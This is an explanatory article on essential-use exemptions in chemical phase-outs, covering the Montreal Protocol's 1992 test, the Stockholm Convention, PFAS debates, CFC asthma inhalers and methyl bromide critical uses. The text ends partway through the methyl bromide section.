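# Essential-use exemptions: what phase-outs leave in use when substitutes fall short

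## What an essential-use exemption is

An essential-use exemption is permission to keep using a product that a government or treaty has otherwise banned, because the use is necessary and the product has no acceptable substitute. Regulators grant these exemptions mostly for hazardous chemicals, where a complete ban would also remove some things people badly need. A government that withdrew artificial intelligence (AI) from most uses but kept it in critical ones would need the same kind of exemption, and regulators have more than thirty years of experience with such exemptions under chemical treaties.

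The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, required developed countries to stop making and importing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which destroy ozone, by 1 January 1996. Russia's aerospace industry still relied on one of them, the solvent CFC-113. In 2009 the parties, meaning the states that have joined the treaty, accepted that no adequate substitute existed, according to *Decision XXI/5*, published by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). In 2012 they allowed Russia to make and use 95 tonnes of CFC-113 during 2013. According to UNEP's *Decision XXIV/4*, an expert committee had found no feasible alternative, and Russia had named 2016 as the last year of use. The parties also told Russia to look harder for old stocks it could import instead. For 2015 they allowed 75 tonnes and, in UNEP's *Decision XXVI/3*, encouraged Russia to complete the phase-out by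 2016.

An essential-use exemption differs from a carve-out, which is a use that the ban never covered and for which nobody has to apply. Garnett and Van Calster (2021) note in *The Concept of Essential Use*, their legal history of the idea, that the 2013 Minamata Convention on Mercury leaves out mercury products for military use and for traditional or religious practices. An exemption also differs from a delayed deadline. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries until 2010 to stop making CFCs, and they did not have to prove that any use was essential before then. A phase-down, such as the one the protocol's parties agreed in 2016 for the refrigerants that replaced many CFCs, lowers the permitted total in steps without taking it to zero.

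### The test of 1992

The parties wrote their test at a meeting in Copenhagen in 1992. UNEP's *Decision IV/25* requires four conditions to be met. Two determine whether a use is essential, and the other two determine whether anyone may make or import more of the substance for that use.

The use must be necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, a phrase the parties widened to include "cultural and intellectual aspects". There must also be no available alternative that is technically and economically feasible and acceptable for health and the environment. On this wording, a use can still qualify if the only substitutes work in a laboratory but are not sold, cost more than users can afford, or are themselves poisonous.

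The third condition is that users have taken all economically feasible steps to minimise the use and its associated emissions. The fourth is that existing stocks, banked or recycled, cannot supply enough of the substance at the right quality. Existing stocks matter because the Protocol bans production and import, so anyone who holds old CFCs may go on using them without permission. For 1994 the parties approved no new production of halons, a family of fire-extinguishing gases, because substitutes existed for most applications and recycled halon would cover the rest. UNEP's *Handbook on Essential Use Nominations* (2005) reprints that decision and the procedure that developed around the test.

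### From nomination to decision

A company applies to its own government, not to the treaty bodies, usually in the autumn, and the government decides whether to nominate the use. Nominations must reach the treaty's secretariat by 31 January. The secretariat passes them to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, a standing body of experts, which assigns each one to a specialist committee. Committee members sometimes visit the factories. By 30 April the panel either recommends the use or reports that it cannot. A working group of the parties discusses the report in June or July, and the parties decide at their annual meeting later in the year, when they can attach conditions. If they approve the use, the government can authorise the applicant to buy the substance. The Protocol, in UNEP's words, "authorises but does not mandate production", so the applicant still has to find a manufacturer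 willing to sell.

The nominating government bears the burden of proof and must answer twenty questions. Several concern only CFC inhalers for asthma, the best-known use of the test. The rest cover matters such as which alternatives the government investigated, why it rejected them, and what it did to find recycled stock. The government must also state whether a regulation requires the use and, if so, what it is doing to change that regulation. This matters because a safety standard written around the old product can by itself make a use look essential.

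What the parties grant is narrow: a fixed quantity of a named substance for a fixed period. They review the quantity every year and the essentiality of the use every two years. (In an emergency the secretariat, after consulting the panel, can approve up to 20 tonnes between meetings.) By 2005 the panel had recommended only four uses:

- inhalers;
- certain cleaning and bonding steps in making rocket motors for the Space Shuttle;
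- laboratory and analytical work;
- firefighting with one type of halon in Russia.

It had declined to recommend an exemption for servicing refrigeration equipment. Laboratory work has a global exemption, so states do not each have to submit a nomination, but the parties have removed tests from it one by one, such as forensic fingerprinting from 2002.

### Where the idea came from

The concept is older than the treaty. Garnett and Van Calster trace it to 1978, when the Carter administration banned "non-essential" aerosol sprays under US toxic-substances law, affecting nearly $3 billion worth of sales. Canada and several Nordic countries took similar action. The American ban applied to a class of consumer products, and some delegates in Copenhagen in 1992 still thought in terms of product types. The minutes record the view that air conditioning might be essential in one context and "a mere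 luxury" in another, and that luxuries that damaged the environment would have to be given up. The parties instead kept a general ban on the substances and allowed exemptions for essential uses.

The idea then received little attention outside the ozone treaty. In 1980 the US Supreme Court, in a case about benzene, required regulators to base standards on measured thresholds of risk, and according to Garnett and Van Calster, that approach spread to trade law and to the European Union. Regulators who use thresholds focus on how much of a chemical is dangerous and treat what it is used for as secondary.

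### The Stockholm Convention's two forms

The Stockholm Convention of 2001 covers persistent organic pollutants, chemicals that stay intact for a very long time and can spread around the world. When the parties list a chemical, they decide which uses may continue, and a state that wants one of those uses notifies the secretariat. The convention contains no equivalent of the 1992 test.

Some of these permissions are specific exemptions, which expire automatically. A registration lapses five years after the listing takes effect, unless the state chose an earlier date or the parties grant an extension. Once no states remain registered for an exemption, no state can register for it again, according to the Stockholm Convention's *Expiration and Withdrawal* page. The others are acceptable purposes, which have no end date and exist only for chemicals that the parties restrict rather than eliminate.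 The Stockholm Convention's *Specific Exemptions and Acceptable Purposes* page lists two registers of acceptable purposes, one for DDT (for malaria control) and one for PFOS, an industrial fluorochemical. The parties review whether the need continues, but an acceptable purpose stays in place unless there is a decision to end it.

Cousins, De Witt and colleagues (2021) observe in *Finding essentiality feasible* that states can register for either without giving a justification. A state must show a continuing need only if it wants an extension, and by 2021 none had applied for one.

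Exemptions have no fixed criteria, so the reasons for them vary a good deal. In *Data Requirements for Implementing the “Essential-Use” Concept in Chemical Legislation*, Figuière, Wang and colleagues (2025) reviewed the 48 exemptions that the Convention's expert committee had recommended up to November 2023. The committee cited a lack of alternatives in 28 cases and health or safety in six, but never the functioning of society. Thirteen recommendations rested purely on practical grounds, such as letting people keep articles they already owned until these wore out.

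The parties have also granted more exemptions than their experts advised. They granted time-limited exemptions for PFOA, a chemical related to PFOS, in photographic coatings and some filtration membranes, although the committee had seen those industries already moving away from it. Some states had insisted that their own manufacturers lacked a substitute. The parties can also add exemptions after a ban. In 2023 they banned UV-328, an industrial chemical, with exemptions for five sectors, and two years later they allowed it in aerospace and defence as well, as Down To Earth's *Ominous exemptions* reported.

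### Five questions and a measure

Exemptions with similar names can differ in who decides, what test applies, how much they allow, when they expire, and who has to prove the case.

| | Montreal essential use | Stockholm specific exemption | Stockholm acceptable purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The parties, on expert advice, for each nomination | The parties, on listing the chemical; states then register themselves | The parties, on listing the chemical; states then register themselves |
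| Test | The four conditions of 1992 | No fixed criteria | No fixed criteria |
| Cap | A tonnage for each state and use | No general tonnage limit | No general tonnage limit |
| End date | Fixed in each decision | Five years, barring an extension | None, but periodic review |
| Burden of proof | On the state, at every nomination | On the state, but only for an extension | No justification needed to register |

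The residual share measures how much of a banned product is still in use. It is the quantity still used under an exemption divided by the quantity used before the phase-out. Suppose a country uses 20,000 tonnes of a solvent a year, then bans it but exempts one aircraft-maintenance process that uses 600 tonnes a year. The residual share is 600 / 20,000, or 3 per cent. If the process uses only 150 tonnes a year ten years later, the share has fallen to 0.75 per cent.

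The residual share depends on the denominator. If the maintenance process also used 600 tonnes before the ban, its own residual share on the first day is 100 per cent, even though the ban has removed 97 per cent of the country's consumption. A low overall share may therefore show only that most of the market was easy to replace. To learn whether substitutes are reaching the exempted use, one has to follow that use itself. The exempted total also leaves out users who draw on old stocks, because they need no exemption under the Montreal rules.

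### The argument over PFAS

The Montreal test covered relatively few substances. In *The concept of essential use*, Cousins, Goldenman and colleagues (2019) proposed extending it to per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS), a family of more than 4,700 industrial chemicals that hardly break down in the environment. Assessing the risk of each one separately would take far too long, so under the proposal regulators would treat the whole family as a concern and sort its uses. Some uses are merely nice to have, such as ski wax, dental floss and water-repellent surfer shorts, and governments could ban these even where no substitute exists. Others matter but have substitutes, such as firefighting foam at commercial airports. The remaining uses are essential, such as surgeons' gowns for long operations, because the alternative, gowns with a plastic layer, keeps fluids out but may not breathe well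 enough.

The scientists who made the proposal conceded that some uses would be hard to classify, and they insisted that no use stays essential permanently. Military firefighting foam shows both points. Some armed forces maintained that only PFAS foams could put out very large fuel fires. But a technical standard also required the US military to use fluorinated foams, so it could not have switched however well the alternatives performed.

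The European Commission, the EU's executive, adopted the idea in its 2020 chemicals strategy and set out criteria in April 2024. *Guiding criteria and principles for the essential use concept in EU legislation* (2024) defines a use of a "most harmful" substance as essential if it is necessary for health or safety or critical for the functioning of society, and if there are no acceptable alternatives. The Commission said that nobody had ever defined the Montreal criteria further, so it listed needs that qualify, from clean water to the protection of monuments. Convenience, leisure, decoration and luxury do not normally count. Context also matters, so a substance might qualify in an aeroplane's engine but not in its carpet. An alternative is acceptable if it is safer and performs well enough for society, even if it does not satisfy every customer. The Commission also thought time limits and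 reviews would be useful in most cases. But the criteria have no legal effect until legislators write them into particular laws, and the Commission left those laws to specify who decides whether a use is essential. The EU-wide PFAS restriction, still under review in early 2026, does not explicitly refer to the concept, according to *Persistent, Mobile, Toxic*, a study of warning labels.

The industry wants to know who will decide which uses are essential. The Chemical Industries Association, the UK trade body, warns that judgements will differ between people, places and governments, and that a use which looks dispensable today may matter a great deal in the next emergency. It also warns that if bans on non-essential uses remove most of the market, production may become unprofitable, leaving essential users with permission to use a chemical that nobody supplies. Others object to sorting chemicals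 by use at all. Food Packaging Forum's *Essential use concept to aid PFAS phase out* reports one complaint that medical devices and dental floss contain the same inert fluoropolymers, so the end use should make no difference to the hazard.

In their 2021 reply, Cousins and colleagues argued that an assessor should ask what a chemical does in a given product, whether society needs that function, and whether something else could provide it. Nobody has to decide whether the chemical itself is essential. In cosmetics, for example, PFAS help creams spread, but other ingredients do too, and several brands had already reformulated. They pointed out that inert polymers can release other PFAS over their life cycle, which a hazard assessment of the finished product would miss. They also noted that no party to the Montreal Protocol had ever sought an exemption for a luxury. They named food, water, shelter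 and security as needs of society, according to a summary by the Food Packaging Forum, but did not claim to have a universal list and left the judgement to each jurisdiction.

People who try the essential-use test can usually classify a use, but not always. In *Identifying non-essential uses to phase out substances of very high concern*, researchers applied draft criteria to companies' requests to keep using such substances in the EU. They classed 55 per cent of the uses as essential and 10 per cent as non-essential, and found about a third too complex to classify, partly because the companies had supplied too little information. Regulators can demand more information, but disagreements about values are harder to resolve. In *Regulating “forever chemicals”*, Suffill, White and colleagues argue that chemists and toxicologists are well placed to judge alternatives, but that deciding what society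 needs calls for wider public involvement. In *Chasing the essence of essential use*, Garnett and Van Calster give the example of a PFAS raincoat, which is a leisure item for most people but may be essential for a Welsh sheep farmer.

Still, the objection concerns the least used part of the test under the Stockholm Convention, where the experts never relied on the functioning of society. They based their recommendations far more often on alternatives, which raises the awkward question of whose alternatives count. ClientEarth, an environmental law group, complains that the EU's present system judges substitutes from the narrow viewpoint of the applicant and its customers, with no agreed limit on how much performance they should be willing to lose. The PFOA exemptions raise the same difficulty between states. Figuière and colleagues ask whether a phase-out has to wait until every company has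 found a substitute, and neither the 1992 test nor the Commission's criteria settle this.

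## CFC inhalers for asthma

When developed countries stopped making CFCs in January 1996, hundreds of millions of people with asthma or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a narrowing of the airways caused mostly by smoking) depended on inhalers that contained them. The parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed that inhalers passed the 1992 test and allowed new CFCs for them. They renewed the exemption every year, though the quantities they allowed eventually fell almost to zero, and UNEP (2016) announced the final phase-out twenty years after the ban began.

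### Why a new propellant meant a new medicine

A metered-dose inhaler is a small pressurised can that holds a drug mixed with a liquefied gas, the propellant. When the patient presses the can, a valve releases a measured amount of the mixture. The propellant evaporates almost at once and leaves a mist of drug particles, which the patient breathes in. The particles have to be the right size because large ones stick in the mouth and throat, and very small ones are exhaled or pass into the bloodstream, according to UNEP's *2010 Report of the Medical Technical Options Committee* (2010), a survey by the treaty's experts on medical uses.

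Few gases are suitable as inhaler propellants. A propellant must turn liquid under moderate pressure, have a suitable density and dissolving power, and taste and smell tolerable. It must not poison the patient, catch fire or react with the drug. CFCs met all these requirements. According to the European Commission's *Strategy for the phaseout of CFCs in metered-dose inhalers* (1998), CFC-12 usually drove the spray, while CFC-11 or CFC-114 dissolved or suspended the drug. Inhalers made this way were cheap and had a forty-year record of safety.

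Drug companies looked at thousands of compounds and settled on two hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), HFC-134a and HFC-227ea, which contain no chlorine and so do not destroy ozone. The rubber parts of the valves in CFC inhalers did not suit HFCs, so manufacturers developed new rubbers and redesigned the valves (Stein and Thiel, 2017, *The History of Therapeutic Aerosols*). Some also coated the inside of the can to stop the drug from sticking to it. They also needed new manufacturing processes because no acceptable HFC was liquid at room temperature.

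Beclomethasone, a steroid that reduces inflammation in the airways, would not form a stable suspension in the new propellant, so 3M dissolved it with the help of alcohol. The resulting particles were typically 1.1 micrometres in diameter, compared with 3.5 in the CFC version, and carried the drug much deeper into the lungs. This was an improvement, but it meant doctors could not assume the new inhaler would act like the old one.

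Health regulators treated each reformulated inhaler much like a new drug and required full clinical trials. In the European Community, each member state ran its own review, which slowed approval further. UNEP's experts wrote that a new product typically took about ten years to reach prescribing doctors, and they put the industry's total development cost at well over $2 billion. The first HFC inhaler, approved in Britain in 1994, contained salbutamol (albuterol in the United States), the common drug for quick relief of an asthma attack.

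Dry powder inhalers, another substitute, had existed for decades and need no propellant because the patient's own breath draws in the drug. By 1998 they made up as much as 85 per cent of inhalers in some countries, especially in Scandinavia and the Netherlands, where some governments had encouraged them. But the patient has to inhale hard enough to break up the powder. Young children may not manage it, and by one estimate that UNEP's experts cite, up to 30 per cent of elderly COPD patients could not do so with common devices. Dry powder inhalers served most Swedes with asthma, but the patients who could not use them were the best argument for keeping the exemption open while companies worked on HFC versions.

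### From 10,000 tonnes to 183

The European Commission estimated that in the late 1990s the world used about 10,000 tonnes of CFCs a year to make some 500 million inhalers, or about 20 grams per inhaler. The figure is rough. Stein and Thiel assume a fill of only 10 grams, while the IPCC's *Safeguarding the Ozone Layer and the Global Climate System* (2005) puts annual use between 1987 and 2000 higher, at 15,000 tonnes.

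The quantities that governments permitted are easier to establish, at least for some years. In the table, the European figures are the amounts the parties approved, and the American figures are the amounts the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then allocated to companies. The Russian and Chinese figures for 2010 and 2011 are UNEP estimates based mainly on the exempted quantities, and those for 2014 and 2015 come from the parties' decisions.

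| Party | Tonnes of CFCs permitted for inhalers |
|---|---|
| European Community | 7,546 (1996); 6,635 (1997); 5,610 (1998); 5,000 (1999); 200 (2008) |
| United States | 1,820 (2005); 1,002 (2006); 167 (2007); 63 (2009) |
| Russia | 212 (2010); 212 (2011); 212 (2014) |
| China | 652 (2010); 741 (2011); 235 (2014); 183 (2015) |

The parties granted the last exemption for CFC inhalers, 183 tonnes for China, in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXVI/2*. This was 1.8 per cent of the 10,000 tonnes of the late 1990s, even though the use of inhaled treatment doubled over the same twenty years, according to UNEP.

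Permits and use did not fall at the same speed, however. The United States allocated 63.0 tonnes for 2009, according to EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2009), but UNEP's experts found that American manufacturers used 339 tonnes that year. The rest came from US stockpiles, which fell from almost 3,000 tonnes at the end of 2005 to 525 tonnes four years later. Permits shrank by 97 per cent between 2005 and 2009, but use in 2009 was still about 13 per cent of its 1999 peak of 2,645 tonnes.

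### How the parties closed it

In 1996 and 1997 the parties asked governments to request evidence from each applicant that it was researching alternatives and educating doctors and patients about them, and to have health authorities speed up their reviews. The parties also required every developed country that nominated inhalers to submit a national or regional transition strategy by 31 January 1999. UNEP's *Review of essential-use decisions* (2008) collects these decisions.

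The strategies required governments to say when there were enough alternatives to withdraw CFC inhalers. The European Community sorted inhaled drugs into six categories and proposed to withdraw CFCs from a product or category once patients had a sufficient number of alternatives. Two of the categories, quick-relief drugs such as salbutamol and inhaled steroids, accounted for about 80 per cent of its CFC inhalers, so a few successful reformulations could end most of the use. The Commission expected Europe to need no CFC inhalers by 2003, but the parties still authorised 200 tonnes of CFCs for 2008, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 April 2008* (2008). The treaty's technical panel had also been too optimistic in 1997, when it expected the need to be minimal by 2005.

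In 2000, the parties made the piecemeal approach part of the treaty's procedure through Decision XII/2. Once a country judged that CFCs were no longer essential for a particular active ingredient, it had to notify the secretariat, which published the list, and every nominating country had to cut its request accordingly. The decision also made it hard for the exempted use to grow, because any CFC inhaler that a developed country approved after 31 December 2000 had to pass the essentiality test individually instead of being covered by the general acceptance of inhalers.

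Regulators considered each active ingredient separately, so a few hard cases did not delay the rest. By 2006 every EU member state had declared CFCs non-essential for salbutamol inhalers, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision* on that year's quantities. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set an end date for albuterol first, then in 2010 set dates for seven more drugs or combinations, the last at the end of 2013.

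A country could still move slowly by delaying its declaration. In 2002 the parties noted "with concern the slow transition" in some countries (UNEP Ozone Secretariat, *Decision XIV/5*). A year later, in Decision XV/5, they agreed that from their 2005 meeting onwards they would authorise no CFCs for a developed country that had not submitted a plan to end its domestic use of CFC salbutamol inhalers. The plan had to include a specific date after which the country would stop nominating them. Nominations also had to list the active ingredients, intended market and quantity for each use, so a country could no longer request a single total for "inhalers".

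Under this rule, a government that failed to set an end date for CFCs in the easiest drug to replace risked losing them for the difficult ones too. In April 2005, the year in which the rule began to apply, the FDA announced that albuterol inhalers with CFCs would no longer be considered essential after 31 December 2008. It is hard to prove that the treaty rule caused the announcement, but the timing is consistent with that, and the FDA did not move the date.

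Governments reviewed exemptions annually and could grant less than the treaty's parties allowed. For 2007 the parties had authorised 1,000 tonnes of CFCs for the United States, which had submitted its request two years earlier. The FDA then reviewed each company's production plans and stocks, and applied the parties' rule that no manufacturer should hold more than a year's supply. EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2007) gives the final allocation as 167 tonnes, with none for albuterol. One manufacturer protested that it would need CFCs to meet demand for albuterol. Others welcomed the decision, including one that said it had already raised its output of HFC inhalers.

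When EPA proposed its allocations for 2005, GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) argued that the agency should refuse CFCs to companies that were not working on replacements. GSK had won US approval for an HFC albuterol inhaler in 2001, so it had an interest in closing the exemption. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, filed similar comments. In *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2005), EPA replied that the parties had told governments to request information about research but had not told them to deny anyone CFCs for lack of it. EPA also could not remove albuterol from the exemption until the FDA had formally declared it non-essential. It allocated 1,820.48 tonnes that year, out of the 1,902 that the parties had authorised. The early demands for research therefore put little direct pressure on American companies, while the FDA's end date removed the largest use.

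### Developing countries, Russia and China

Developing countries did not need exemptions until their own ban took effect in 2010. Perhaps twenty had factories making CFC inhalers, often locally owned. The treaty's Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay for conversions, approved $52.2 million for inhaler projects, but most were unfinished by the deadline, so several governments applied for essential-use exemptions. By then, the parties had rewritten the older decisions to require transition strategies and salbutamol plans from developing countries too.

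Price was the main obstacle. HFC inhalers from multinational companies generally cost more than local CFC ones, and poor patients could not afford them. Local manufacture changed this. Cipla, an Indian company, eventually sold 51 different CFC-free inhalers, and India announced in October 2010 that it had finished its phase-out, which it had planned for 2013. Bangladesh brought its end date forward by four years, to 2012. Its manufacturers expected to be able to make five times as many HFC inhalers as the country used, at prices close to those of the CFC versions.

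Scarcity of the old propellant was a weaker incentive to switch. Once manufacturers had to buy from stockpiles, the price of medical-grade CFCs rose from about $4–5 a kilogram to $12–16. At 20 grams an inhaler, this raised the propellant cost from roughly 9 cents to 28 cents per inhaler, an increase that matters to a factory owner but would not by itself pay for a new production line.

Russia's exemption outlasted its technical justification. The country used about 240 tonnes of CFCs a year between 2007 and 2009, all for salbutamol inhalers. Its two manufacturers had already formulated HFC versions at their own expense, but they lacked $4–6 million for equipment because an international programme that paid for Russia's CFC phase-out in the 1990s had excluded inhalers. Imported CFC-free inhalers were on sale, but Russian patients were sensitive to price and the domestic CFC product was the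 cheapest. Russia planned to finish the phase-out by the end of 2012 but missed that date. The parties noted the delay "with concern" in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXV/2* and granted another 212 tonnes for 2014. Russia said it would not ask again, and the following year's decision authorised CFCs only for China.

China was the slowest to phase out CFC inhalers, for several reasons. Its use of CFCs for inhalers was growing by 15 to 30 per cent a year around 2010, as wider medical insurance brought in new patients. Domestic companies had started work on HFC inhalers in 2002 and filed for approval of a salbutamol version in 2004, but by 2010 they had not begun production. Imported HFC inhalers were available but cost considerably more. China was also allowed to make medical-grade CFCs for itself and Russia, so it did not face the shortage that worried other countries. Salbutamol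 made up 73 per cent of China's exemption request, and the government scheduled the phase-out of CFCs in inhalers for salbutamol and the remaining drugs for 2016. In 2012 the treaty's experts still regarded China as the only country without technically satisfactory alternatives, a conclusion that IPAC, the inhaler manufacturers' international association, quoted with approval.

UNEP's experts also found that American regulations still listed three medical aerosols as essential uses of ozone-depleting substances after the FDA's 2010 rule, though these exemptions had no practical effect. The United States had never nominated any of the three under the treaty, all had common alternatives, and the manufacturer of at least one had stopped selling it.

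### What American patients paid

Before the switch, Americans could buy cheap generic albuterol inhalers. The HFC versions were branded products under patent. 3M filed the first patent application for an HFC inhaler in 1988, and Stein and Thiel report that four drug companies and two propellant makers came to hold nearly half of all such patents. The ban on CFC albuterol inhalers at the end of 2008 therefore also removed generic competition.

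Anupam Jena, a health economist and physician at Harvard, and three colleagues measured the ban's effect in a 2015 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They followed nearly 150,000 privately insured people with asthma between 2004 and 2010, according to RAPS's *FDA Ban on CFCs in Asthma Inhalers Raised Costs*. The patients belonged to 77 health plans, according to Harvard Medical School's *Out of Breath and Out of Pocket*. HealthDay's *Environmental Concerns Led to Jump in Cost of Asthma Inhalers* reported that patients' average payment for each albuterol prescription rose from $13.60 in 2004 to $25 in 2009, then dipped slightly. The researchers put the increase at 81 per cent.

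Patients used slightly less albuterol afterwards, but the researchers saw no apparent effect on hospital stays, emergency visits or outpatient visits for asthma. MDedge's *Albuterol costs soared after CFC inhaler ban* quotes their main reservation, that people without insurance faced larger increases and were not in the data. The finding is reassuring about patients who could afford an extra $10 or so, but it doesn't show what happened to those who had to pay the full price.

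Costs began to rise before the ban took effect. Insured patients paid about $14 a prescription until 2006 and between $18 and $25 from 2007. Some manufacturers had stopped making CFC inhalers early, and Dooley (2006), in *The Beat*, described drug stores running short while the replacements, which cost up to three times as much, were still scarce. Some companies were reluctant to commit to the new inhalers while the cheaper ones remained on sale. A publicly known end date leads manufacturers to stop making the old product early, which can leave patients without medicine if the substitute is still scarce.

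The editors of *JAMA Internal Medicine* wrote that the environmental benefit of the ban remained unclear while manufacturers had plainly gained, as the price of an inhaler rose from about $13 for a generic to more than $50, according to OINDPnews' *JAMA Internal Medicine articles on the impact of the CFC to HFA* (2015). Inhalers were a small remnant of CFC use by then, but keeping the exemption until cheap HFC inhalers arrived would have made it last as long as the patents. It would also have forced companies that had already converted to compete with a cheaper product that the treaty was supposed to end.

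The propellant did not cause the higher price of HFC inhalers, either. By 2010 bulk CFCs cost more than HFCs, and in Bangladesh, where several local firms made HFC inhalers, patients paid about the same for both kinds. Economic feasibility is part of the 1992 test, and in the United States it depended heavily on how many companies were free to make the alternative. Patent holders can still set the price of a substitute after regulators have checked that it works.

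### The replacement's own hazard

HFCs do no harm to the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Over a century, a tonne of HFC-134a warms the climate about 1,430 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide. The switch still helped the climate, because CFCs are worse. IPAC's rough estimates, which UNEP's experts published in 2010, compare the emissions from 200 doses of medicine, in kilograms of carbon dioxide or its equivalent:

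| Device | Emissions per 200 doses (kg) |
|---|---|
| CFC inhaler | 150–200 |
| HFC-227ea inhaler | 60–80 |
| HFC-134a inhaler | 20–30 |
| Dry powder inhaler | 1.5–6 |

Two puffs from an HFC-134a inhaler cause slightly more warming than producing a can of cola. But people take so many puffs that manufacturers were using about 4,000 tonnes of HFCs a year for inhalers in 2010, and UNEP's experts expected that to rise to between 7,000 and 10,500 tonnes by 2015.

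The arguments that had protected CFC inhalers were soon made for HFC inhalers. At a treaty meeting in 2014, IPAC congratulated the parties on the near-disappearance of CFCs and urged them to preserve HFC inhalers. It cited the treaty's experts, who had found that avoiding high-warming propellants altogether was "not yet technically or economically feasible". Many patients could use dry powder inhalers instead, but some still could not inhale hard enough to use them, as in 1998.

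Manufacturers have taken up two propellants with a much smaller effect on the climate, HFC-152a and HFO-1234ze(E), although in 2010 UNEP's experts doubted that companies would pay for a second reformulation, given what they had just spent on the first and how little patients would gain from it. *Metered Dose Inhalers*, a page from the fluorocarbon industry, puts a dose from an HFC-152a inhaler at about 20 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent, against 200–300 grams for HFC-134a, which brings it close to dry powder. One European company announced an HFC-152a inhaler in 2019 and aimed to launch it by the end of 2025. In May 2025 the British medicines regulator approved the first inhaler with HFO-1234ze(E), a version of AstraZeneca's COPD treatment Trixeo. Other drugs need their own reformulation and approval before they can switch, as they did when CFCs were phased out.

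## Methyl bromide and halons: how the form of an exemption affects what remains

The exemption for CFC inhalers had a tonnage limit and a yearly review, and the exempted amount fell to zero. Better substitutes were reaching patients during the same years, so the inhaler case alone doesn't show how much those controls contributed to the decline. Methyl bromide, a fumigant, allows a rough comparison because the Montreal Protocol gave it two exemptions, one with a limit and a review and one without. Halons, the fire-extinguishing gases, are a third case, in which production stopped and users have since relied mostly on old stock.

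### Two exemptions for one fumigant

Methyl bromide is a gas that kills insects, fungi and other pests. Growers inject it into soil before planting, and traders use it on harvested crops and cargo. Manufacturers made about 76,000 tonnes of it for agriculture in 1991, according to the Congressional Research Service (2004). Methyl bromide also destroys ozone, and the parties to the Protocol brought it under control in 1992. Developed countries had to stop producing and importing it by 1 January 2005, and developing countries ten years later.

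The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, lists three exceptions for methyl bromide: material that factories turn into other chemicals, "critical" uses, mostly in farming, that the parties approve after the deadline, and quarantine and pre-shipment treatment of traded goods. Quarantine treatment kills particular pests that a country wants to keep out, while exporters use pre-shipment treatment to meet official rules that cargo be free of pests in general. The limits never covered this third use, so it is strictly a carve-out, though the treaty's experts call it an exemption. Governments report how much they use, but there is no cap.

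### The critical-use test

Under the essential-use test, a use must be necessary for health, safety or the functioning of society. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/6*, which the parties adopted for methyl bromide in 1997, instead requires that losing the chemical "would result in a significant market disruption". It does not specify how many growers must lose money, or how far prices must rise, before a disruption is significant, and leaves that judgement to the government that nominates the use. The parties asked their expert body, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), to review governments' claims about alternatives and stocks, but not their claims about markets.

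The condition on alternatives is looser too. A substitute counts only if it is available to the particular user and "suitable to the crops and circumstances of the nomination", so a method that works on one farm may not rule out an exemption on another. Small commercial differences can therefore affect the decision. Phosphine, another fumigant, takes more than 96 hours to treat cocoa beans, while methyl bromide takes 24, and the delay costs manufacturers money.

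Cocoa beans qualified as a critical use in the United States. So did tobacco, ginger, pistachios, and golf courses and turf, according to EPA's *List of Critical Uses*, although all of them later came off the list. Golf courses would have had difficulty meeting the 1992 test. Their inclusion also seems to contradict the observation by Cousins and colleagues that no party had ever sought an exemption for a luxury, unless critical uses are excluded.

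The critical-use test is stricter than the essential-use test in one respect. Governments have to show an appropriate effort to evaluate alternatives, bring them to market and get them approved, and developed countries must have research programmes in place. The essential-use test had no such condition, and the parties only later added something similar for inhalers.

### The dispute over the first nominations

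For 2005, governments submitted more than 140 nominations totalling 18,704 tonnes, of which the United States asked for 10,754. The parties needed an extraordinary meeting in 2004 and the next regular one to settle the quantities. They approved 16,050 tonnes, of which the United States received 9,553, or 60 per cent, according to TEAP's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024).

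PAN Europe, an anti-pesticide group, complained that the European Union had obtained exemptions equal to roughly 27 per cent of its 1993 methyl bromide consumption even though feasible alternatives existed. Chemical companies replied that they could not foresee substitutes for every use in the near term, and growers expected to have to use costlier, less effective treatments. The Congressional Research Service's *Methyl Bromide and Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* records both positions.

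The American stockpile was harder to explain. The test allows new production only if existing stocks cannot supply enough, yet US companies held 12,994 tonnes at the end of 2004, more than the country's whole exemption for 2005. TEAP partly defends such stockpiles on the grounds that they belong to private companies, which may hold them for quarantine work or for customers abroad and need some reserve to trade. But the parties judged American need without knowing how much the country already had. EPA published the 2004 figure in September 2006, long after the parties had settled the quantities for 2005, and the United States gave no opening stock in its first accounts to the treaty bodies.

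### What happened to the two tonnages

The first critical-use permits were generous, but later ones were less so. The table uses TEAP's figures for the tonnes the parties approved.

| Year | All countries | United States | European Union | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 16,050 | 9,553 | 4,393 | not yet bound |
| 2007 | 9,161 | 6,749 | 689 | not yet bound |
| 2009 | 5,255 | 4,262 | 0 | not yet bound |
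| 2011 | 2,343 | 2,055 | 0 | not yet bound |
| 2013 | 611 | 562 | 0 | not yet bound |
| 2015 | 745 | 377 | 0 | 333 |
| 2017 | 290 | 0 | 0 | 255 |
| 2019 | 117 | 0 | 0 | 82 |
| 2021 | 70 | 0 | 0 | 36 |
| 2023 | 53 | 0 | 0 | 19 |

The parties approved 2.85 tonnes of methyl bromide for 2025, for strawberry plants in Canada (UNEP Ozone Secretariat, *Decision XXXVI/8*), which was 99.98 per cent less than twenty years earlier. No government submitted a new nomination in 2026, and TEAP (2026) regards the phase-out of these uses as complete.

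The procedure reduced the quantities. In 2004 the parties told governments to avoid increasing consumption, barring unforeseen circumstances, and to submit a strategy for ending their critical uses. TEAP's committee started from the last approved quantity when assessing each new request and recommended less where it found a workable alternative. A grower who wanted the same amount as the year before therefore had to explain why there was still no workable alternative.

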